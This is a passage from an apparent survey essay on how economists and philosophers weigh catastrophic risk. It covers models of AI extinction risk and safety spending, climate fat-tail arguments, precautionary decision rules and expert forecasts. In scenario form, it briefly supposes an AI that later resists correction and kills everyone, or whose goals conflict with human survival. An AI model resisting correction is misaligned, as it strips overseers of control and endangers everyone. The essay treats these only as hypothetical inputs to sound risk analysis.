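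### A limit of 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter result. They consider transformative AI, meaning AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that growth can explode only if AI also takes over the important decisions, since slow human decision-making would otherwise hold the economy back. Their hypothetical planner, acting for all of humanity, therefore chooses between growth of 1.75 percent a year with no risk from AI and growth of 30 percent a year with some chance that the AI's goals conflict with human survival and everyone dies at once.

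In the baseline case, where *n* is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3 percent, the planner should develop transformative AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. If *n* is 1, the limit is about 45 percent. If *n* is 0.7, the planner should go ahead at any risk short of certainty, because the value of explosive growth is then infinite.

Growiec and Prettner also let extinction come later:

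- If extinction is certain, the planner goes ahead only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3 percent, everything after that date makes up about 0.28 percent of the value of an endless future, so this is almost the same limit in another form.
- If the AI starts out safe but might later resist correction and kill everyone after 50 years, the planner accepts a chance of up to 1.2 percent.
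- If the hazard keeps rising as humanity gets richer, the planner never goes ahead.

The limit on risk is strict because well-being has a ceiling when *n* is above 1, however much people consume. In the baseline case, that ceiling is 2. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, at which life has no value. Their published limits fit a world in which people now consume about 47,000 times that level, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could subsist on one dollar a year. Well-being is then already 1.99, so growth can add almost nothing, and hardly any risk is worth taking for it.

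This assumption also makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's 2024 model. If we use Jones's figure and keep the other baseline inputs, the limit rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. With Jones's figure, the limit is 59 percent when *n* is 1 and 8 percent when *n* is 2. A higher *n* still makes the planner much more cautious, but the 0.28 percent limit is so low mostly because of the high value placed on life.

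There may be good reasons to value humanity's survival above the sum of what individuals would pay to protect their own lives. Growiec and Prettner note that people may accept a risk of their own death more readily than humanity should accept a risk of extinction, because when one person dies, others survive and can have children. But they don't use this argument to set the value of life. Their value follows from how they measure consumption.

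### Paying to reduce the risk

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts by noting that a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the payment over that time, paying roughly 5 to 10 percent of their income each year. But that is what removing the whole risk is worth, so the right amount to spend depends on how much risk each dollar removes.

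Jones starts with a 1 percent risk that arrives after ten years. He assumes that safety work can remove at most half of it, and that spending an entire year's output would eliminate half of that removable part. With these inputs, the optimal spending in his model is 15.8 percent of output every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

| Change to the baseline | Recommended spending, share of output per year |
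|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in 33 percent of the runs, usually because the risk was small or hard to reduce. These percentages reflect the ranges Jones chose, not the probability that spending is worthwhile.

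The recommended amounts in this version of the paper, from March 2025, have a problem. Spending 15.8 percent of $85,000 every year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, so the program costs about four times what it is worth. The model appears to count the safety gained from ten years of spending but deduct only one year's spending from consumption. When all ten years of cost are included, the first dollar spent returns only about 40 cents in the baseline case, and the efficient amount of spending is zero.

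A simpler version of Jones's argument still holds. Spending 1 percent of output for ten years would cost $8,500 per person. At $10 million a life, that is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.915 percent. Nobody has good evidence on whether safety work can achieve this. Still, the first few billion dollars would probably achieve more per dollar than a program costing about $29 trillion, a year's US output. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that only about 400 people worldwide worked on aligning AI with human goals in 2022, and that spending on reducing catastrophic AI risks was only around $50 million in 2020.

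Lashkari also questions how well safety spending works. Jones compares AI to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Lashkari points out that people could see whom the virus was killing and knew what it cost to stay at home, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what safety spending would achieve. He suggests climate change as another comparison. The United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of its output on limiting it.

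Growiec and Prettner also calculate willingness to pay, with *n* set to 1. To remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because consumption in that scenario grows by 30 percent a year and would return to its starting level after about seven years. The figure is a poor guide to what people should give up today, when growth is far slower. It also measures only what safety is worth to the planner, not whether any amount of spending could make AI safe.

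Shulman and Thornley argue that governments would already spend much more on preventing AI and other catastrophes if they applied their ordinary cost-benefit methods consistently. If the United States could reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all of its roughly 340 million people by a tenth of a percentage point, it would prevent 340,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per death prevented, that reduction would be worth $3.4 trillion.

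They prefer this method to longtermism as a guide for democracies because it limits spending to what citizens would pay, which can include paying to protect their descendants. Counting only citizens is a drawback when the danger is global, because an American analysis would then leave out about 96 percent of the people an extinction would kill.

### Counting the years of people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks which course gives people alive today the highest life expectancy. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could develop treatments that stop or reverse aging.

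In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Let *x* be the probability of failure. Building it immediately raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

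which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. The result depends on the length of the lives that success would bring. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent is a break-even point for a choice between now and never. Bostrom's later models add the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate today (2.5 percent), *m*₁ the rate after success, and *k* the rate at which research reduces the remaining risk. The best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

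(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, people should launch when the risk falls to about 19 percent. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2 percent of people would die during that year whom a successful launch would have saved. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year, people should wait until the risk falls to 3.4 percent.

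Bostrom then discounts later years at 3 percent, assumes life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and counts each extra year of life somewhat less than the one before. The table, calculated from his formulas, gives the best delay as these changes are added one by one.

| Starting risk | Risk removed per year | Life-years only | With 3% discounting | Life also twice as good | Extra years also count for less |
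|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

In this sequence, discounting supports a longer wait because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that success would bring. A better life after launch supports an earlier launch. The speed of safety research matters at least as much as either. The danger soon passes if research is very fast, but if it is very slow, people die during the wait for little added safety. Even under the most cautious of these models, the recommended launch carries risks that most people would find shocking. In the second row, the recommended launch still has a 21 percent chance of killing everyone after 8.4 years of waiting.

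Safety research may also speed up once researchers have a finished system to study. Bostrom models a burst of very rapid progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, and then a long slowdown. In his model, the best pause often starts just after the system is ready and lasts from a few months to a few years. In many of his scenarios, reaching that stage sooner is also better.

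This conclusion assumes that researchers will learn much more from the finished system than from its predecessors, and that the system will not cause a catastrophe while they study it. Bostrom's model puts the whole risk of an AI catastrophe at launch. He does consider that the world might become more dangerous during the pause, and finds that doubling ordinary death rates would shorten the best delay.

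In another version, the decision-maker learns how dangerous the system is from tests. They start by treating seven risk levels, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely, and run a new test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk fails a test 30 percent of the time. The best plan is then to launch sooner after repeated passes and later after failures. The tests are weak, since they barely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, and they are useful only if developers act on the results.

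The best launch date also differs between people. A healthy 20-year-old has more reason to wait than someone old, sick or poor, who has less to lose and may not live through a long delay. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worst off would favor an earlier launch.

### What the life-year count leaves out

Bostrom deliberately sets aside the interests of people who don't exist yet, the moral status of digital minds, and more exotic questions such as whether we live in a simulation. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong in ways that an ideal delay would not.

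Critics answer that the exclusions largely determine the result. People alive today care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many want their children to flourish, want humanity to continue, or want to live in a world they understand. A calculation on their behalf could include those wishes without giving separate weight to the interests of future people.

Suppose we add to the simple model that each person values humanity's survival as much as *K* extra years of her own life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. The highest acceptable risk becomes 1,360 / (1,400 + *K*). If *K* is 40, about as many more years as people now expect to live, the limit falls only from 97 to 94 percent. It falls to 49 percent if *K* is 1,400, and to 9 percent if *K* is 14,000. Mild concern for humanity's future therefore barely changes Bostrom's conclusion, but very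 strong concern overturns it.

Bostrom has replied that he regards the narrow view as one component of a more plausible view, not as a complete ethics, and that it is useful to work out what it implies. He also notes that concern for relatives can favor launching earlier as well as later, because people with aging parents have a reason to want an earlier launch. This answers the point about families better than the point about humanity, since wanting humanity to continue is a reason to hurry only if some other danger threatens it.

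The surgery comparison raises a problem of consent. A patient can weigh the risk and refuse the operation, but whoever launches superintelligence chooses for everyone, including people who would prefer an ordinary lifespan to the gamble. Adding up expected life-years does not show that anyone has the right to make that choice.

In the model, death is also the worst possible outcome. But a failed or misused system could leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death and would last longer if medicine had extended their lives. Including such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk. On the other hand, Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would raise the tolerable probability of misalignment.

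Finally, other research might extend lives without superintelligence. If medicine alone raised remaining life expectancy to 400 years, the break-even risk would fall from 97 to 71 percent. Bostrom accepts that such advances would justify longer delays. When he tests a sudden drop in mortality to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause gets longer, though not dramatically, at a 3 percent discount rate, and can get much longer at 1.5 percent. But he treats a medical breakthrough as a separate scenario and does not include a probability for it in the main models.

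### Why the answers differ

| Calculation | Who counts | Horizon | Value of extra consumption or life | Benefit assumed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's 2024 model | An average living person | Until society stops using AI | *n* of 1 or 2 | Growth of 10% | Total risk of 33% or 4.4% |
| Growiec and Prettner, baseline | Humanity, as one average person | Unlimited, discounted at 3% | *n* of 1.5 | Growth of 30% instead of 1.75% | Proceed below 0.28% |
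| The same, lower *n* | The same | The same | *n* of 1 | The same | Proceed below 45% |
| Bostrom, simple model | People now alive | Their remaining lives, undiscounted | Every year counts equally | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | Proceed below 97% |
| Bostrom, last column of the delay table | People now alive | Their remaining lives, discounted at 3% | Extra years count for less | Long lives, twice as good | From a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, wait 8.4 years and launch at 21% |
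| Jones, 2025 model | Americans now alive | Danger arrives in 10 years | *n* of 2, $10 million a life | Lower risk from AI that companies build anyway | Spend 15.8% of output a year, as published |
| Shulman and Thornley | A country's present citizens | That of ordinary government analysis | Citizens' willingness to pay | Fewer catastrophes of several kinds | Spend much more than now |

The survey medians of 5 and 10 percent fall in the middle of this range. Someone who accepts them would reject transformative AI in Growiec and Prettner's baseline case but approve it if *n* were 1. People who agree about the size of the risk could therefore still disagree about what to do.

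The largest disagreement is over whose deaths count as losses. Growiec and Prettner add up the well-being of an average person over all future time. An ordinary death doesn't reduce that total, because the average person's consumption continues, but extinction ends it. In Bostrom's calculation, ordinary deaths are the main harm from delaying AI, and extinction is bad only because it kills the people now alive. Growiec and Prettner do consider that AI might reduce other causes of extinction, but they think those are far less likely than extinction by AI. The benefit Bostrom counts is that AI would prevent deaths that are otherwise almost certain. No observation could show which calculation is right, or what the right rate of pure time preference is.

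Evidence could reduce the disagreement over some other inputs. Economists can observe whether AI raises growth to 10 or 30 percent. Medical trials can show whether treatments developed with AI extend lives, though they take years. Researchers can measure how well particular safety methods work on existing models, which would help replace Jones's guess about effectiveness and Bostrom's guess about the speed of progress. But these results may not hold for much more capable models, and some of the evidence would arrive only after the decision to build them.

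Economists can estimate the value of a year of life and the parameter *n* from people's choices about jobs, savings and insurance. Those choices involve small risks to one person, so applying the estimates to a risk that everyone would bear together takes a moral judgment. The evidence can still show that some inputs, such as a year of life worth 430 years' consumption, don't describe how people actually value their lives.

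### Spending and proceeding

Even people who would accept a high risk from AI should be willing to pay a great deal to reduce it, because the more they value AI's benefits, the more they gain from making it safe. In Bostrom's simple model, people should accept a 50 percent risk if the only alternative is never to build superintelligence. Lowering that risk by one percentage point would still give each person 14 more expected years of life (1 percent of 1,400).

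Spending the efficient amount on safety doesn't guarantee that AI is safe enough to build. In Jones's published baseline, a risk of 0.67 percent remains after that spending. Growiec and Prettner's baseline planner would still refuse to go ahead, while someone who used Jones's 2024 model would accept that risk for growth of 10 percent a year. The 2025 paper doesn't address this choice because it assumes that development continues.

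In practice the two decisions are hard to separate. Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. If developers must test a model for six months before they train the next one, they pay for the tests and also delay whatever benefits the next model would bring. A budget for safety research includes the money spent on tests but not the delayed benefits.

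## When losses are catastrophic and probabilities unknown

The calculations for climate and AI multiply the size of a loss by its probability. If the worst outcomes get worse faster than they get less likely, the expected loss is infinite and the calculation gives no usable result. Nobody can do the calculation at all without a probability they can defend.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much consumption people today should give up so that people about two centuries from now have one more unit for certain. An extra unit is worth little to people who are rich and a great deal to people who are nearly destitute. The answer is therefore the average of its value across all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. (Weitzman also discounts the result, which the example below leaves out.)

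Suppose consumption is 1 today and will fall to 1/2ʲ with probability 1/2ʲ, where *j* can be 1, 2, 3 and so on. There is a one-in-two chance that it halves, a one-in-four chance that it falls to a quarter, and so on. If *n* from the Ramsey formula is 2, an extra unit is worth 1/*c*² to people who consume *c*. Each step then adds (1/2ʲ) × 4ʲ = 2ʲ to the average:

2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + …

This sum has no limit. An analyst who stops at the fifth step gets 62, one who stops at the tenth gets 2,046, and one who stops at the twentieth gets about 2.1 million. The outcomes beyond the twentieth step have a combined probability of only one in a million, yet including them makes the sum infinite. If each step were instead eight times less likely than the one before, the sum would be 7, and an analyst who stopped at the fifth step would get 6.8.

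The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, probabilities shrink exponentially or faster as outcomes become more extreme, and in a fat tail they shrink more slowly. Weitzman argues that people who learn about a danger from limited evidence should expect a fat tail. If consumption growth followed a bell curve whose spread scientists knew, the tail would be thin and the average value of an extra unit of consumption would be finite. But scientists have to infer the spread from a limited number of observations, so they can't rule out that it is much larger than it seems. Averaging over all the possible spreads gives a curve that looks almost the same in the middle but has a fat tail. Far out in that tail, the value of an extra unit grows faster than the probabilities shrink, so the average is infinite for any finite amount of data. Weitzman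 calls this the dismal theorem.

To apply it to climate change, he combines 22 studies of how much carbon dioxide warms the planet and adds the gases that thawing soils might release. He estimates a 5 percent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He calls these numbers "unbelievably crude", and they now look high. In 2021 the UN climate panel judged that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause 2 to 5°C of warming, though that range leaves out the extra gas from soils.

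Weitzman makes the average finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which civilization ends, so he doesn't conclude that people should spend everything they have on cutting emissions. He derives this minimum from *M*, civilization's equivalent of the value of a statistical life, expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption. For an individual life, *M* is around 100. He presumes it is much higher for civilization, but nobody knows how much higher. If *M* is 1,000 and *n* is 2, people should give up 83 percent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe. With the same *n* and the same risk, the share is 33 percent if *M* is 100 and 98 percent if it is 10,000.

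### What survives the replies

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objects that the standard utility function has absurd implications near zero consumption. For example, it implies that the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy all consumption, even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10²⁰. Nordhaus would instead treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

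He also points out that a fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite, because *n* matters too. In the example above, the sum is only about 2.4 if *n* is 0.5. To measure how fat the tail is in practice, he examined changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of the periods and by more than half in 1.1 percent. He estimates the tail's exponent, which is higher when severe collapses are rarer, at about 4.2 for all these declines. By his rule, even an exponent of 3 would make the expected loss infinite only if *n* were at least 4, which he considers unrealistically high.

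This evidence is weaker than it looks. For the largest collapses, Nordhaus estimates an exponent of only about 2.3, so by his own rule an *n* of about 3.3 would be enough. His rule also seems to set the threshold one unit too high, since in the example above the exponent is 1 and the sum is already infinite when *n* is 1. Finally, when nations collapsed, other countries could still send food, credit and aid, which would not be possible in a global collapse.

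In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) caps the value of an extra unit of consumption. He compares two distributions for warming, each with a roughly 10 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 10°C is 0.7 percent under the thin-tailed distribution and 4.1 percent under the fat-tailed one. He assumes 10°C of warming destroys 91 percent of consumption, a far larger loss than in DICE. The table, calculated from his formulas with *n* = 2, shows the average value of an extra unit of consumption if that value stops rising at a given temperature.

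| Value stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a low cap, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending than the fat-tailed one, because it makes moderately severe warming more likely. Pindyck concludes that climate policy can't be decided on the fatness of the tail alone. He adds that climate change is one of several possible catastrophes. If there were twelve and people would pay 10 percent of output to prevent each one on its own, paying that much for all twelve would take 120 percent of output.

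Weitzman anticipated that economists would cap the loss. He answered that a cap replaces infinity with a finite number that depends on where the cap is set. Pindyck's fat-tailed results support this, since they nearly triple as the cap rises from 5 to 20°C. Analysts cannot determine from observation where to set the cap.

In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) reviews the objections and finds that most of them defeat only Weitzman's particular model. One objection is that the theorem concerns only the first tiny unit that people set aside for the future. If that unit is infinitely valuable, they should set something aside, but not everything. In the example above, people who could store consumption with complete safety would put away about 37 percent of it. Millner replies that climate policy offers no such safe store. Cutting emissions makes a catastrophe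 less likely without ruling it out, so the expected loss can stay infinite however much people spend.

Another objection is that physics limits warming. If the climate is very sensitive to carbon dioxide, it also takes much longer to reach its final temperature, so warming by any given date may have an upper bound. Millner accepts this but points out that a bound on temperature doesn't limit the damage. Many economic models imply that some consumption would continue even if the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. If consumption would reach zero at a temperature the planet might reach, the expected loss is infinite again whenever *n* is at least 1.

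Millner finds that only the objection to the utility function is sound. A function that limits how bad zero consumption can be gives finite answers, and for plausible inputs those answers are not very sensitive to the tail. But someone has to decide where to set that limit. Asking the public would not settle this, because the answer depends on how the analyst combines people's views. Millner shows that society's expected loss can be infinite even if each person regards catastrophe as only finitely bad. In some cases, a tiny minority of extremely cautious people determines the result.

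The replies therefore refute the infinite loss, but not the sensitivity to remote outcomes. Weitzman (2011) writes that he is far more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its technical form. Nordhaus suggests a way to check for this sensitivity. A planner deciding how far from a fault to allow buildings can start with the earthquakes expected once a century, then add those expected once in a thousand years, once in ten thousand, and so on. If the safe distance soon stops changing, the planner can ignore anything rarer. If it keeps growing, the answer depends on the rarest earthquake the planner includes.

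### Rules for unknown probabilities

Even a capped calculation needs probabilities, and for some dangers nobody can give a defensible estimate. Economists often call this "uncertainty", and reserve "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known. Some statisticians think a rational person should always form a best guess, while others have proposed decision rules that don't require one.

Suppose a government can restrict a technology or allow it. Allowing it might cause a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion, while restricting it removes that danger at a known cost. The only estimates of the catastrophe's probability range from 0.1 to 20 percent.

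| Rule | Government restricts if the cost is below |
|---|---|
| Expected loss, using the lowest estimate | $0.1 trillion |
| Expected loss, using the highest estimate | $20 trillion |
| Minimax regret: make the largest possible regret as small as possible | $50 trillion |
| Maximin: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad | $100 trillion |

Regret is the difference between what the government loses and what it would have lost with perfect foresight. If restriction costs $30 trillion, the government's regret is $30 trillion if it restricts a technology that would have been harmless, and $70 trillion if it allows one that causes a $100 trillion catastrophe. A fifth rule, due to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes. With a weight of 5 percent on the worst outcome, the government restricts if the cost is below $5 trillion,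 just as it would if it had estimated the probability of catastrophe at 5 percent.

Maximin is the most cautious of these rules, and it is plainly too cautious as a general guide. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York who must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Under maximin, she should stay in New York because the plane to Chicago might crash. The example counts against using maximin everywhere, but since the chance of a crash is known to be tiny, it doesn't rule out using maximin when probabilities are unknown.

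The philosopher Stephen Gardiner uses this distinction in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He borrows John Rawls's conditions for using maximin from *A Theory of Justice*. Decision-makers should follow maximin only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum it secures, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic. The flight to Chicago fails the first condition, but Gardiner thinks climate change plausibly meets them all. Barrage and Nordhaus's finding that a 2°C limit costs only a little more than their efficient path supports him on the second condition.

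In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle, one that forbids any step that might cause serious harm, would forbid every option, including inaction, because they all carry risks. Banning nuclear power, for example, avoids accidents but may lead a country to burn more coal. Sunstein does support a narrower rule for catastrophes. When regulators can't assign probabilities to the worst cases, they may take special measures to eliminate the most serious ones, as long as they consider the cost of those measures and whether the measures create catastrophic risks of their own.

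### Dangers on both sides

Maximin faces a serious problem when precaution carries catastrophic risks of its own. Restricting AI might leave humanity without a defense against a pandemic, or let a less careful developer take the lead. If restricting AI and not restricting it could both end in extinction, their worst outcomes are equally bad and maximin can't choose between them. Gardiner's principle doesn't apply here because no option guarantees an acceptable minimum. Sunstein's rule requires regulators to compare the two dangers, but without probabilities it offers little help in deciding which is greater.

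A critic can also object that these principles rely on probabilities even though they are meant to work without them. Gardiner has to exclude some outcomes as unrealistic, which is a rough judgment about likelihood. He can answer that such judgments are easier to defend than precise figures. Weitzman makes one when he calls asteroid and biotechnology disasters "extremely unlikely" and a climate disaster "only" very unlikely. He reasons that astronomers know much about past collisions and that natural selection has already tested countless genetic combinations, whereas the planet has never received so much greenhouse gas so quickly. People can accept this ranking without agreeing on any numbers, but they can't determine from it how much to spend when protection is expensive.

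The condition about gains also requires a value judgment, and people disagree about it in the case of AI. Anyone who hopes for the very long lives that Bostrom describes would deny that gains beyond a safe minimum matter little. Gardiner's principle could still apply to AI if the restriction were a short delay that gave up only a small part of those gains.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies precaution to AI more directly. It argues that states have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about its probability. This duty supports regulating AI, but it doesn't specify how much states must reduce the risk.

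### Estimates of AI catastrophe

Researchers' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, somewhat below the medians in the survey by Grace and colleagues. The median among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, was 0.38 percent.

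For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute then asked 22 people with opposing views to work out why they disagreed. After weeks of discussion, the concerned group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent and the skeptical group's was 0.12 percent. Under the expected-loss rule, a government that trusted the concerned group would pay more than 160 times as much to remove the risk as one that trusted the skeptics. The groups were much closer on the chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, which the skeptics put at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come.

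The estimates vary partly because people are estimating different outcomes. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. A permanent dictatorship could count as an existential catastrophe without killing anyone. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median estimate was 3 percent for AI causing human extinction and 12 percent for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

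Past accuracy is only a limited guide to which group to trust. The tournament's median expert expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2035. AI systems reached it in 2025. The experts came closer, but both groups' dates were too late, and forecasting AI's capabilities is different from forecasting whether it will kill people.

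The full range of estimates may matter less to a decision than where it falls relative to the break-even probability. If restricting a technology costs $1 trillion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the break-even probability is 1 percent, and the skeptics' and the concerned group's estimates support opposite choices. If the catastrophe would cost $10,000 trillion, the break-even probability falls to 0.01 percent, and both estimates support restriction.

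Participants in the 2024 study also tried to make the disagreement easier to resolve by looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected one of the best questions they found to reduce the disagreement by only about 5 percent.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, address the deeper problem that analysts can't list all the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. Drug regulators may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is. To identify the dangers of AI, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. The teams would repeat the process as they thought of new dangers. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism.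 In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

In the basic insurance model that Carpenter and colleagues start from, the expected yearly loss is the number of events expected per year times the average loss per event. A scenario expected once in 500 years with an average loss of $2 trillion would add $4 billion a year to the expected loss. Such calculations would give decision-makers estimates they can compare and challenge, and a detailed scenario can make a vague fear look less likely. But underwriters have no record of AI catastrophes, so their figures would still be judgments. The model also has Weitzman's problem. If the losses have a fat enough tail, the average loss is infinite.

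### Does the tail prove that ethics must fix the limit?

The replies to Weitzman show that economists can still compare costs and benefits when losses are catastrophic and probabilities unknown. They can cap the loss, report results for a range of probabilities, or use a rule designed for unknown probabilities, such as maximin, although maximin makes the comparison very crudely. So a defender of the limit-first view can't conclude that moral judgment has to set the limit just because standard cost-benefit analysis fails in the cases that matter most.

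The repairs require moral judgments, since no evidence shows what civilization is worth or how pessimistic a government should be on behalf of its citizens. But the cost-benefit view can accept such judgments as inputs, as it already does when economists choose a discount rate. Not knowing how likely catastrophic losses are does not establish the stronger limit-first claim that people are owed protection up to some level, however much others would gain by exposing them to more risk.

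A capped calculation can itself produce a strict limit on risk. With Weitzman's utility function and *n* at 2, no increase in consumption, however large, would compensate people for a risk of catastrophe above about 1 percent if *M* is 100, or about 0.1 percent if *M* is 1,000. These limits depend on what people are assumed to want, so they would be looser if AI also lengthened lives, and they would change whenever economists revised *M*. Anyone who thinks a limit should stay fixed when those estimates change needs an argument about what people may do to one another, and that argument would also have to apply to dangers with well-known probabilities.

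## Whether duties fix the limit before costs are counted

Philosophers and lawyers have made four main arguments that people who create a danger may owe others protection even when total benefits exceed total costs.

| Argument | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | A policy passes the cost-benefit test if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. | A payment that nobody makes does nothing for the losers. | Passing the test doesn't justify the policy to the losers. |
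| Aggregation | In a sum, enough small gains to many people can outweigh the deaths of a few. | Nobody with a small gain at stake has a claim as strong as someone who may die. | The sum can't decide between them. |
| Consent | People may gamble with their own lives, but they need a justification that others can accept before they gamble with theirs. | Most people whom climate change or AI puts at risk have not consented, and future people can't. | A favorable total doesn't justify the gamble. |
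| Rights | Everyone has a right to life, health and subsistence. | A right holds even when violating it would raise total well-being. | Nobody may impose a risk that violates these rights, whatever the benefit. |

Only the argument from rights implies that some risks are forbidden whatever the benefit. The others imply that a net benefit is not enough to justify a risk, and they leave open what would be enough.

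### Compensation that nobody pays

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Few policies meet that standard, so in 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed weaker ones. A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they don't, and Hicks's if the losers could not pay the winners enough to give it up. Cost-benefit analysis roughly applies this Kaldor–Hicks test, measuring gains and losses in money.

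Suppose a factory is worth $50 million to its owners and customers, and its smoke does $30 million of harm to the village downwind. The factory passes Kaldor's test because its benefits exceed its harm by $20 million. If the owners pay the villagers $35 million, everyone gains. But the factory still passes if the owners pay nothing and the villagers are left $30 million worse off. *The Ethical Poverty of Cost-Benefit Methods* concludes that Kaldor efficiency can help governments choose means but not ends, which need an independent moral standard.

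Defenders of the test reply that governments make thousands of decisions, so people who lose from one will usually gain from others. That is plausible for roads and drains within one country, but less so for climate change, where many of the same poor countries lose from each additional tonne emitted. Anyone a policy kills cannot gain from later decisions. Compensation can also be impossible to deliver. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the leukemia rate among 1,000 people from 1.0 to 1.5 percent. About 15 of them fall ill, and nobody can tell which five would have stayed healthy without the chemical.

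The result can also depend on whether the analysis measures what people would pay for something or what they would accept to give it up. Suppose the villagers would pay $30 million for clean air but, if they already had a right to it, would demand $80 million to give it up. The factory then passes if they have no such right and fails if they do. Steven Kelman's influential ethical critique, *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), concludes that someone must decide who has the right before the analysis can begin. The economist Robert Solow answered in *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a set of replies to Kelman, that textbooks had long distinguished the two measures. This is true, but the distinction doesn't tell an analyst which measure to use for the villagers.

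Even a payment that leaves everyone better off can be unjust. In *Do not ask for morality*, the philosopher John Broome gives the example of a man whose noise keeps his neighbor awake until she pays him to stop. Both gain, but she has paid for quiet that he already owed her.

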